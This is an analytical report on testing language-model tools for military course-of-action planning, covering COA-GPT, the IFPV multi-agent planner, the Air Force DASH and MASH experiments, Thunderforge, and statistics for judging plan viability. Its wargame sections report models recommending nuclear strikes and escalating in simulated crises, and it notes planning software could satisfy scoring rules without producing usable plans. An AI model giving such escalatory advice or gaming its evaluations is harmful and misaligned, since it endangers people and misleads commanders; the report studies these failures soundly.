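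COA-GPT is impressively fast, since it produced a plan in seconds and would need no retraining for a new map. The evidence that its plans are good is weaker. A good part of the tactics came from the feedback, which specified the targets to attack. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because each of its units followed one order for the whole battle, while the human and the trained programs could react. The points they list include none for taking the objective, so a plan could score well by accepting losses to destroy enemy units near the bridges. Five plans per version are too few to show how often the model would produce a terrible one.

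### A team of planners and an opponent that reacts

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 Turbo, and designers no longer rely on a single prompt. The US Air Force has tried out machine-generated options in its DASH experiments, and the Pentagon plans to bring AI agents into battle planning through a project called Agent Network. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, describe a newer design from Zhengzhou University in China. Its test mission is an air strike, in which bombers have to destroy a command centre behind layered air defences while fighters escort them and suppress the defenders' fire. The system works in seven steps:

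1. **Reading the intent.** The system takes the commander's written intent and a structured list of positions, damage, ammunition and weapons.
2. **Finding routes.** An agent called Pathfinder proposes several routes that avoid the main threats.
3. **Assessing them.** A second agent, Analyst, runs a quick simulation of each route and estimates its chance of success, its losses and the time it would take.
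4. **Writing the plan.** Planner turns the best material into timed orders for each aircraft, including when to launch missiles.
5. **Checking the rules.** Validator, which is ordinary rule-based software, looks for violations such as using more missiles than an aircraft carries. If it finds one, it sends the details back to Planner for repair.
6. **Fighting the plan.** A simulator carries out the orders exactly as written against an opponent that predicts where the bombers will go and aims its defences accordingly. The opponent uses a small language model that Huang and colleagues trained on recordings from the same simulator, with extra weight on predicting the bombers.
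7. **Scoring.** The system ranks plans by their success rate, minus penalties for losses, ammunition and straying from the planned path.

Huang and colleagues report that their planning team raised mission success from 72% to 86% compared with a single call to a language model, a relative increase of 19.4%. They also report that the average number of friendly aircraft lost, which they call operational cost, fell from 2.28 to 1.33, a relative decrease of 41.7%.

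Both gains come from a test against a weaker opponent that does not predict the bombers' movements. Another test used the stronger one and compared the team with four single models:

| Planner | Success rate | Aircraft lost per run |
|---|---|---|
| IFPV's planning team | 61% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 1.36 |
| GLM-5 | 13% | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 3% | 2.29 |

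The team still had the highest success rate, but Gemini lost slightly fewer aircraft. The two tests probably used different conditions, since the team lost fewer aircraft against the stronger opponent than against the weaker one. The fall from 86% to 61% therefore cannot be attributed to the opponent alone.

The comparison also favors the team because it can simulate its routes and repair its mistakes, while the single model gets one attempt. A fairer comparison would let the single model draft ten plans and keep the one that did best in the same quick simulation. Removing Pathfinder cut success to 65%, below the single call's rate, so much of the gain depends on good routes. Conventional search can also find good routes, but Huang and colleagues did not compare the team with a search-based planner or a human staff. They also did not test the team without Validator, so it is unclear how many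 faulty plans Validator caught.

### Invented facts and impossible moves

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present something false or unsupported as fact. A model planning the supply run might write that engineers have reinforced the weak bridge, because reports about weak bridges often continue that way. A model can also repeat a familiar story instead of working from the situation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes Napoleonic wargames in which the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened in the game.

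The usual safeguard is to supply the facts as a structured list and reject any plan that departs from it. This works well for units and coordinates. COA-GPT gives every unit a number, so a few lines of code could catch an order to a unit that does not exist. Assumptions such as "the enemy's reserve will stay in the south" are harder to check because they may appear only in the plan's prose. The method also fails if a language model compiled the list from written reports, because the check will then accept anything the model invented. Requiring a source for each assumption would help, since an officer could at least look up the cited report.

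A plan with correct facts can still be impossible to carry out. Huang and colleagues list conflicting orders, use of more ammunition than is available, and manoeuvres that no aircraft could fly. People introduce some of these errors. For example, the sample plan in COA-GPT's instructions uses an order, "move_unit", that is not one of the two permitted. Checking and repair can handle violations of any limit that engineers have written down.

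A plan can satisfy every rule and still fail. Huang and colleagues had a language model rank seven plans from their descriptions. The model ranked one plan fourth, but that plan led to severe losses in the simulator and ranked sixth there. Human experts also ranked it sixth, and their list differed from the simulator's only in the order of the top two. Human experts may therefore be a better check than another language model, though seven plans are too few to establish this.

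A simulator is a stronger check only if the enemy in it is competent. Huang and colleagues let three different opponents defend against the same planners' work. These are the success rates in the easier scenario:

| Who wrote the plans | Against the simple opponent | Against GLM-5 | Against the specially trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 100% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 7% | 67% | 4% |

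When GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, played the enemy, it made weak plans look good. A headquarters that relied on it would have approved plans that even the simple opponent usually defeated. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO Arctic wargame that tested, among other things, whether experts would find an AI adversary's behaviour realistic. Even an opponent that experts find realistic can miss the flaw in a plan.

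The simulator's physics matter as well. In IFPV, the chance that a shot hits depends on distance:

p = p₀ [α + β(1 − d/R)], with α + β = 1

p₀ is the weapon's basic hit probability, d is the distance to the target and R is the weapon's maximum range. If α were 0.4, a shot at maximum range would hit 40% as often as one at point-blank range. Suppressing fire lowers the chance of a hit further. The simulator's map is flat, so a plan can't gain an advantage by having aircraft fly behind a ridge. The opponent also learned from this simulator, so playing against it would not reveal that terrain is missing.

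An external check therefore has to be independent of both the language model and the simulator. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) cites a working group on wargame validity that warned against deciding outcomes with only one technique or a few fixed ones. The group described the opposite of a valid game as one that "appears valid and deceives the ...". Before anyone acts on the best plans, it would be sensible to run them in a second simulator built by different people.

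### Wording, chance and similar plans

A language model can give different advice when asked the same question on different days. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) repeated a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot assistant and got a different list of suggestions for no apparent reason. That assistant ran on GPT-4 Turbo, but newer models still have this problem.

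The language of a prompt can greatly change a model's recommendations. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win and that a launch would bring immediate victory without retaliation. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five other models showed no such effect because they recommended launching in most or all runs in every language.

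A seemingly harmless instruction about which language to reason in mattered almost as much. In a scenario where the nuclear-armed side was already winning, Sonnet recommended launching in 40% of English runs. The figure rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to do all the analysis in English. It was 37% when the instruction was to reason in Japanese and the rest of the prompt stayed in English. In the original English runs, one of the 13 answers that used moral language recommended a launch, compared with 11 of the 17 that did not. The model writes its reasons and its decision together, so this doesn't establish that the moral language caused the restraint.

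A language model can choose different options even when the question is worded identically. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying the country being advised and the framing. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order. In scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

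One remedy is to ask the model many times and take the most common answer. This removes much of the randomness, but it can also make a frequent mistake more frequent. If a model recommends the worse of two plans in 60% of independent runs, a vote of five runs will choose it 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 runs about 98% of the time. Voting would probably help with DeepSeek, because 78% of its nuclear answers came from questions on which its other runs chose something else. It would help less with Gemini, which was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of responses. When runs disagree, showing the commander the competing plans and the assumption on which they differ would often be better than voting.

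Too little variation is also a problem. League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, so a thousand runs will measure the model precisely without revealing its errors. Three plans from one model may have different names and still all assume that the farm track is safe. The obvious reply is to use several models, and Jensen and colleagues' results indicate when this adds variety:

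| Subject of the decision | Pairs of models with significantly different choices, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Escalation in a crisis | 27 |
| Arms control | 10 |
| Stopping another state's nuclear programme | 5 |
| Acquiring nuclear weapons | 0 |

On the last subject, nearly every answer opposed acquiring them, so a second model would have added almost nothing. The agreement alone does not show whether the answer was right or the models had learned it from similar texts. The models also chose from a short list, so their answers do not measure how similar two freely written plans would be.

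Similar plans could also help an enemy. League and Dawson note that knowing which models an adversary uses may make its decisions easier to predict. An enemy that can obtain the same model could give it a similar situation and prepare for the plans it produces. A better way to get different plans is to give each draft a different assumption, such as that the bridge is down or that the enemy is waiting on the southern road.

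### Models in simulated crises

Concern about language models giving aggressive advice grew in 2024, when researchers put five models in charge of invented countries in a wargame. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. The most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained with human feedback, a common method of making models' answers safer and more useful. The models tested are now several generations old.

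Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 nuclear-crisis games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

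At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulates accidents raised GPT-5.2's action to that level. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when losing. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

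GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, usually by showing restraint while the opponent advanced, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of those eight, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. Still, a staff that tested such a model only in exercises without deadlines could badly misjudge the advice it would give an hour before an attack.

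The rules of Payne's game also reward escalation. The side that takes the stronger action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins. The rules count military losses but not civilian deaths. These rules explain only part of the result, because GPT-5.2 held back under them in the open-ended games and lost.

League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found much less escalation in a game where the models set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute and avoided war, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave that country the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice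 of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose varying the two separately in a test with one model and one scenario.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, offer another explanation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve and contains relatively little about backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts only in private meetings. This explanation is plausible, but it does not account for why adding an objective changed the outcome so much in League and Dawson's game.

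If objectives are the main cause, that would not be very reassuring for military planning, because every operation order states an objective and many set a deadline. A model that is restrained when it can choose its own goals may still propose extreme measures when a commander tells it to take a town by dawn.

### What a game can show about advice to commanders

Payne, Touchent and Jensen and colleagues all tested GPT-5.2, and the results differ enormously:

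| Study | The situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | A game to win, in which a launch brings victory without retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | A two-sided crisis in which stronger actions gain territory | Every game |
| Payne, without a deadline | The same kind of crisis | 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from five options, with no score | Under 2% of responses |

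The figures count different things, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is so wide that no single number describes how escalatory the model is, and a figure from any one of these studies is a poor predictor of the advice a headquarters would receive.

The choice of options also affects the result. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" added. In arms-control scenarios, where the original options were only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate", the models chose "none of the above" in 14 of 24 responses, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Models also chose nuclear threats or strikes more often when advising North Korea (31% of responses) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues rightly decline to call this a bias, because a good adviser would take into account differences in countries' nuclear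 doctrines.

Games are useful for revealing what can go wrong and what triggers it. Payne's results are a reason for any staff to test its own system with and without a deadline, and Touchent's are a reason for an allied headquarters to test its system in more than one language. Jensen and colleagues advise testing the complete system, because its instructions, documents and tools may change how the underlying model behaves. Recording the system's reasoning along with its choices is also useful. *Thumb on the scale* cites an argument from the wargaming literature that the reasons behind players' decisions are more valuable than the decisions themselves. A planning tool's reasons could show whether it recommended a risky attack because of the enemy's position or because of one phrase in the order.

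Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by models provide evidence about models, not about human behaviour in war. A commander can reject a reckless option, but its presence may also make a merely aggressive one seem moderate. None of the three studies in the table showed a commander a model's options. To measure the options' influence, researchers would have to give several staffs the same crisis, provide the options to only some of them, and compare their decisions.

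## Testing whether the generated plans work

The most direct way to test a planning tool is to have people solve similar problems with and without it. The US Air Force has done a version of this in its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each lasts about two weeks. Software teams watch battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and write tools for one step of their work. The battle managers then try the tools in a simulated battle. After the first experiment, in 2025, the Air Force reported three times as many "valid solutions" and said that machine errors were "on par with human error", according to Breaking Defense. The next two experiments produced much more dramatic figures.

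### DASH 2 and the 400-fold speed-up

DASH 2 took place in Las Vegas in July 2025. Six companies and one military team wrote tools to "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The task is hard because one strike may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link, as a captain who took part explains in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

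Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiment, gave reporters the main result. Staff using traditional methods produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned this into a speed-up of about 400 times, which is the ratio of times per option:

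| Comparison | Staff | Software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole set | 960 seconds for 3 options | 8 seconds for 10 options | 120 |
| Time per option | 320 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 400 |

The figure of 400 is right only if every extra option is worth having. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure, saying the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. He did not explain the difference, but the lower figure may include time people spent using the tools.

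The eight seconds do not include the time a person needs to check the options. If an officer needs two minutes for each, ten options take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 options in the middle of a battle. The tools also ranked their options, so a battle manager would look at the top few, and the quality of the ranking matters much more than the number of options.

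Claude also said that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the general's example of a plan that matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. The Department of War's account sounds more favourable because it put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance", although only about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid.

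Both statements can be true. If people and software each get 30% of their options wrong, an officer has about one bad option to find among three from staff, on average, and three among ten from the software. According to Claude, the errors were also subtle, and subtle errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. Neither the Department of War nor DefenseScoop gives the human error rate, so "on par" could mean that both did well or that both did poorly.

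Some of these errors should be easy to fix. A rule that forbids infrared weapons in thick cloud is a hard constraint, like the weight limit on the supply truck's bridge, and software can apply it to every option. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in such checks. Ohlund estimated that a single correction would have raised the 70% score to more than 90%, but this was not tested.

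### DASH 3 and the 97% score

DASH 3, in September 2025, required fuller plans. For example, a bomber might approach its target from several directions, and each approach would need its own refuelling, reconnaissance and suppression of air defences. Other problems included protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the Air Force's official results. Software produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard.

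Chance cannot explain such a wide gap unless the samples were tiny. It is harder to tell how much of the gap came from the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund describes the conditions, several of which favoured the best tool.

The company behind that tool had prepared the data beforehand by putting the numbers into a consistent format, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written material into a form its program could use. The software therefore started with a clean account of the situation, which a headquarters at war rarely has.

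The human participants started at a disadvantage. They had about 20 pages of documents to read before the experiment and an hour to solve problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace, although most of them had trained for air operations. One had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The organisers also replaced the participants' usual command systems with approximations to keep the experiment unclassified. They deliberately put the participants under time pressure, and many forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas the computer, Ohlund said, does not forget.

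The comparison still has some value despite these conditions, because the software had not seen the scenario before either, and staffs do face unfamiliar problems in war. A sergeant at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment, and a tool that fills this gap would be valuable. The result is evidence that a good tool with clean data can help people plan outside their speciality, but it is much weaker evidence that software would beat an experienced team at its usual job.

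The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, announcing an airfield closure or a delay. DASH 3 therefore gives little reason to think the tools had stopped making the kind of error Claude described after DASH 2.

"Viable" is also a modest standard. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains it as whether a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. This is close to feasibility, only one of the Army's five tests. One operator described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but unfinished. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

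Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the Air Force scored, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. They also omit the other tools' scores. This matters because the best of several scores tends to be partly luck. If all seven teams' tools produced viable plans 90% of the time, and the Air Force scored 30 plans from each, there would be a 76% chance that at least one tool produced 29 or more viable plans, a score of about 97%. A fresh test of only the winning tool would remove this effect.

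### How many trials a score needs

The number of plans behind a percentage determines how much it reveals. The table shows the range of true viability rates that would be consistent with a score of 97%, using a standard 95% confidence interval:

| Result | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 32 viable plans out of 33 | 84% to 99.9% |
| 97 out of 100 | 91% to 99% |
| 970 out of 1,000 | 96% to 98% |

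The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If a tool generates 100 plans, 20 for each of five problems, misinterpreting one problem can make all 20 of its plans fail. The effective sample size is then closer to five than to 100.

Even if 97% is exactly right, a commander who receives ten options should expect bad ones fairly often. With independent failures, the probability of at least one bad plan among the ten is:

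1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

If each plan has a 3% chance of being bad and failures are independent, about one in four sets of ten plans contains at least one bad plan. If failures always occur together, for example because all ten plans rely on the same wrong weather report, only 3% of sets contain a bad plan, but every plan in those sets is bad.

The same arithmetic gives worse results for the human plans. At 48% viability, a set of three independent plans has an 89% chance of including at least one that isn't viable and a 14% chance of including none that are. If the DASH 3 scores are representative, an officer with the best tool is far more likely to have a usable plan.

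The commander's chance of getting a bad plan depends on how someone chooses among the ten. Picking at random gives a 3% chance. Picking the plan that looks best may be riskier, because a plan that doesn't account for cloud or leaves out a necessary tanker aircraft needs fewer resources and can look better than a sound one. In the worst case, a flawed plan ranks first whenever the set contains one, and the chance of choosing a bad plan rises to 26%.

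For a plan that software will carry out without review, 97% is far too low for most purposes. Showing that a system does better takes many trials. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some limit, testers need enough clean trials that a system at the limit would have less than a 5% chance of producing them:

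| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing three by the maximum acceptable failure rate gives the approximate number of failure-free trials needed. If one failure occurs, the requirement for the 1% limit rises from 299 trials to 473. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, still has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

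Software can attempt 299 written problems in an afternoon. Running 299 simulator trials with people would take more than 220 hours if each lasted 45 minutes, as the practice runs in DASH 2 did. Counting each problem as a separate trial, at roughly 20 an hour, would reduce this to about 15 hours, but problems in the same run share a map, an enemy and a crew, so they are not fully independent.

### The 2026 experiments

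In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, called MASH, which linked three kinds of tool. The first recommended possible actions against a target, the second matched weapons to those actions, and the third built a course of action around them. A usable system has to link such tools, but linking them compounds their errors. If each tool is right 97% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, all three will be right about 91% of the time, and the full 13 steps would be right about 67% of the time.

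DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that data analysis was "ongoing" and that early trends resembled the earlier successes. The most concrete result is one captain's estimate that, with the tool, the captain's team could do five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one a week before.

By then, the team had also had a week of practice. ExecutiveGov describes the same order in a DASH experiment, in which battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. Some of the improvement may therefore come from people learning the task. A simple remedy is to have half the teams start with the tools and half without them, then swap.

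Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the operators in MASH acted as expert evaluators while giving immediate advice to the developers sitting behind them. This probably helped software development, but it was another weakness of MASH as a test, because people who have helped to improve a tool are not ideal judges of it. The research laboratory's lead for MASH reported a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of courses of action during the second week, but Henley gives no numbers.

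Another DASH experiment, in July 2026, used tools to recommend actions against targets and rapidly generate courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026). Henley describes two improvements. The rules of engagement changed partway through the scenario, which tests whether a tool detects that a previously acceptable plan is now forbidden. Software also measured each run as it happened, with and without the companies' tools. Ohlund said the work focused on game theory and on problems with no perfect answer. Henley again gives no figures for speed or viability, so these reports do not show whether tools have improved on the 97% score.

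### The 36% claim for Thunderforge

DASH concerns decisions that take minutes, while Thunderforge, a Pentagon project for large-scale military planning, deals with work that can take weeks. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, chose Scale AI to lead the project. Anduril and Microsoft are partners, and the first users are the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025).

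The best-known number about Thunderforge, a 36% cut in planning time, comes from Scale AI's marketing. The company's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on the Defense One website, advertises the cut and offers an eBook. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense item about the eBook, attributes the number to independent testing by a "leading defense research organization". According to that summary, planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, and their work was at least as good.

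Neither page names the organisation or the study, or gives the number of teams, the task or the method for judging quality. Until somebody publishes these details, the 36% figure is only Scale AI's claim. It may well be true, since mission analysis involves a lot of reading and summarising, which language models do quickly.

The two versions also differ in meaning, because mission analysis is only one of the seven steps in the Army's planning process. If it takes 30% of a staff's planning time, cutting it by 36% saves about 11% of the total. The phrase "36% faster" is also ambiguous. A 100-minute task would take 64 minutes if the time fell by 36%, but about 74 minutes if the rate of work rose by 36%.

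Scale AI's other publications do not fill the gap. *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), addressed to European governments, describes AI agents as "already working in U.S. combatant commands" but leaves "operational evidence" to later papers in the series. The company's paper on wargaming, *Agentic Warfare*, fairly criticizes current experiments with AI as "fragmented" and "weakly instrumented".

There is some outside evidence from the Army that AI can speed up this kind of work. An experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College, described in Small Wars Journal, compared a traditional staff with an AI-assisted approach to mission analysis. The AI-assisted approach did well on efficiency and written products, but its output needed human oversight. A brigade reported similar benefits from a training rotation in an account published by the Modern War Institute. It used AI to extract tasks,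 limits and deadlines from its orders, and sent a warning order to its battalions within an hour. It found AI most valuable for jobs that involved a lot of clerical work and little judgement. The brigade's account is plausible and useful, but a unit's report of its own success is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

### From simulation to live exercise

None of these results shows that a plan would work against a real enemy. Testers approach that question in steps, each more realistic than the last and more expensive to repeat:

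| Step | What is real | Faults it can reveal | Practical number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written problems | Nothing | Broken limits, invented units | Thousands |
| Computer simulation | Nothing | Plans that fail against the modelled enemy | Thousands |
| Simulator with people | The staff and, ideally, an enemy commander | Confusing plans, weaknesses that a clever opponent finds | Dozens |
| Live exercise | People, vehicles, radios, weather | Mud, jammed links, wrong maps, late units | A few |
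| Shadow use in operations | Everything, but the staff acts on its own plans | Trouble with real data and real deadlines | As many as events allow |

DASH, which used real battle managers and simulated aircraft, belongs on the third step. Shadow use is fairly safe and provides real data, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the force had followed the machine's plan. As a related step, Richards and Arrington suggest that the Pentagon make one headquarters a testbed for a smaller staff that uses AI.

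Hundreds of live trials would cost too much, so live exercises alone cannot show that failures are rare, but they can show whether the simulation is believable. If the simulator predicts that the supply truck will take 50 minutes on the farm track, and five live runs in the rain take between 70 and 80, the model of wet ground is clearly wrong. Five runs are enough to find an error of that size. Engineers can then correct the model and return to the simulator for the thousands of runs needed to show that failures are rare.

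Combat is much harder to check this way than driving. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to calculate the outcome of battles. Physical factors matter, and analysts have drawn useful ratios from a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991. But leadership, morale and tactical skill also matter, and nobody knows how to measure them in advance. A 1988 US Congress publication concluded that no mathematical model can reproduce everything that determines the course of a battle.

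The Lanchester equations, a classic model of combat that Gallitelli discusses, show how much this can change a result. In their best-known form, each side's losses are proportional to the number of opponents still fighting. If side A starts with A units and side B with B, and each B unit is r times as effective as an A unit, the number of A units left when B has none is:

√(A² − rB²)

If A has 100 units against 80 of equal quality, A wins and keeps 60. If the enemy's troops are 50% more effective than A's, A still wins but keeps only 20. If they are 60% more effective, A loses. A planner who underestimates the enemy's training by that much will recommend an attack that destroys the attacking force, even though the plan's calculations are all correct.

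Running more simulations does not correct a wrong assumption in the simulator. Scale AI's *Securing America's Decision Advantage* describes Thunderforge agents that will run thousands of simulations overnight to "validate" courses of action. Suppose a plan needs at least one hit from two missiles. If the simulator gives each missile a 60% chance of hitting, the plan succeeds 84% of the time, and 10,000 runs will estimate this to within about one percentage point. If the true chance is 40%, the plan succeeds only 64% of the time, so the estimate is 20 points too high. According to the naval writer Wayne Hughes, whom Gallitelli cites, forces consistently overestimate weapons before using them in war.

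Simulation can still reliably eliminate plans that run out of fuel, and varying its assumptions can show which ones matter. A result such as "the attack fails if the enemy is more than 1.5 times as effective as our troops" is more useful to a commander than an 84% chance of success, because it shows what the intelligence staff should try to find out.

Success measures can also mislead. During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon used the count of enemy dead to measure progress. Units inflated their counts to please superiors, and the number was a poor guide to the enemy's determination anyway. Gallitelli cites a later study in which only 2% of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure. Planning tools face a milder version of this problem, because developers who know exactly how an experiment scores viability can write software that satisfies the scoring rules without producing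 plans officers would want to use. Testers can reduce the risk by keeping some problems secret and letting outside experts judge a sample of the plans.

### Why test results go out of date

A long run of trials without failure shows how one version of a system performs on one mix of problems, but an opponent can change the mix. Suppose a planner fails in 0.5% of ordinary situations and in 20% of situations where the enemy plants false reports. If 2% of test problems include planted reports, the overall failure rate is about 0.9%, within a 1% limit. If an enemy learns of the weakness and plants reports in 30% of situations, the same software's failure rate rises to about 6.4%.

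*AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a warning from General Randall Reed, the head of US Transportation Command, that opponents may manipulate algorithms and lead planners into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". An average misleads here for the same reason it did with scripted enemy plans, so testers should report the failure rate under deception separately and have a skilled team keep looking for new ways to cause failures. If the team finds none, the system may still have a weakness that is hard to find.

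An updated model has no test record of its own, and small changes to a language model can have large effects. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the researcher Heidy Khlaaf cites xAI's model Grok, which praised Hitler after the company changed the model's standing instructions. Khlaaf sees this as a reason for the Pentagon to keep its testing practices.

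The usual safeguard is to run the same stored set of problems before and after each update. Testers need to compare individual answers as well as totals. Suppose the old version fails 30 problems out of 1,000 and the new one fails 15, but the old version solved ten of those 15. The update is an improvement overall, but officers who have learned where the old version goes wrong will not expect the ten new failures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making repeated benchmarks a formal part of the Pentagon's testing. This would suit software that changes every few weeks, provided testers keep replacing the problems, since developers will tune their tools to a fixed set.

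Modular systems create more versions to test. The Air Force wants to be able to replace any of its planning tools with a better one, and the software that connected the tools in MASH makes this easy. Three interchangeable tools for each of three functions can be combined in 27 ways. Tools that pass their own tests may still fail in combination, for instance if one reports a weapon's range in kilometres and the next uses nautical miles.

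A system that keeps learning in use can change without an update being installed. Its test results describe it only as it was when tested, and an enemy may be able to influence what it learns afterwards. The simplest solution is to freeze the system during operations, let a copy learn from the records, and test the copy before it replaces the original. The system then adapts more slowly, which may be a serious problem when the enemy changes its tactics every week. A compromise is to let the system adjust a few quantities within fixed limits, such as its estimate of driving speed on wet tracks, and to test it at both ends of each range.

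### Testing the picture apart from the plan

Plan quality alone is a poor measure of situation understanding, because a system can choose well for the wrong reasons. Suppose the supply truck's software wrongly classifies the farm track as flooded and takes the southern road. An enemy squad happens to be waiting on the track, so the southern road is the better choice. A test that scores only the plan would give the software full marks, yet the same error may lose the truck the next night. A system may also understand the situation perfectly and choose badly because its objectives are weighted wrongly. Engineers have to identify which fault a system has to know whether to improve its perception or its objectives.

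DASH 3 mostly tested the second ability, at least for the winning tool, because its developers had already put the data in order. A test of situation understanding would give the software the original messages, including late, contradictory and false ones. Testers would pause the simulation at unannounced moments and ask questions based on Endsley's three levels and on the system's knowledge of its own limits:

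| Ability | Example question | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Where is each enemy unit, and how old is the report? | Units missed, units invented, errors in position |
| Comprehension | Which unit threatens the bridge? | Agreement with the facts of the scenario |
| Projection | Where will the enemy's reserve be in an hour? | Accuracy of the stated probabilities |
| Self-assessment | Which reports are missing or doubtful? | Share of removed or false reports that it identifies |

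A simulator makes this practical because the testers know the true position of every unit. In a live exercise, tracking devices can record most of these positions.

Forecasts need a score that penalises false confidence. The Brier score is a common choice. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose the enemy attacks from the south in six of ten exercises. A system that gives the southern attack a 90% probability every time scores 0.33, while one that always gives it 60% scores 0.24. Both rate the south as the more likely direction, but the first forecast would lead a commander to leave the north almost undefended. A system that could tell which exercises were more likely to bring a southern attack would score better than either.

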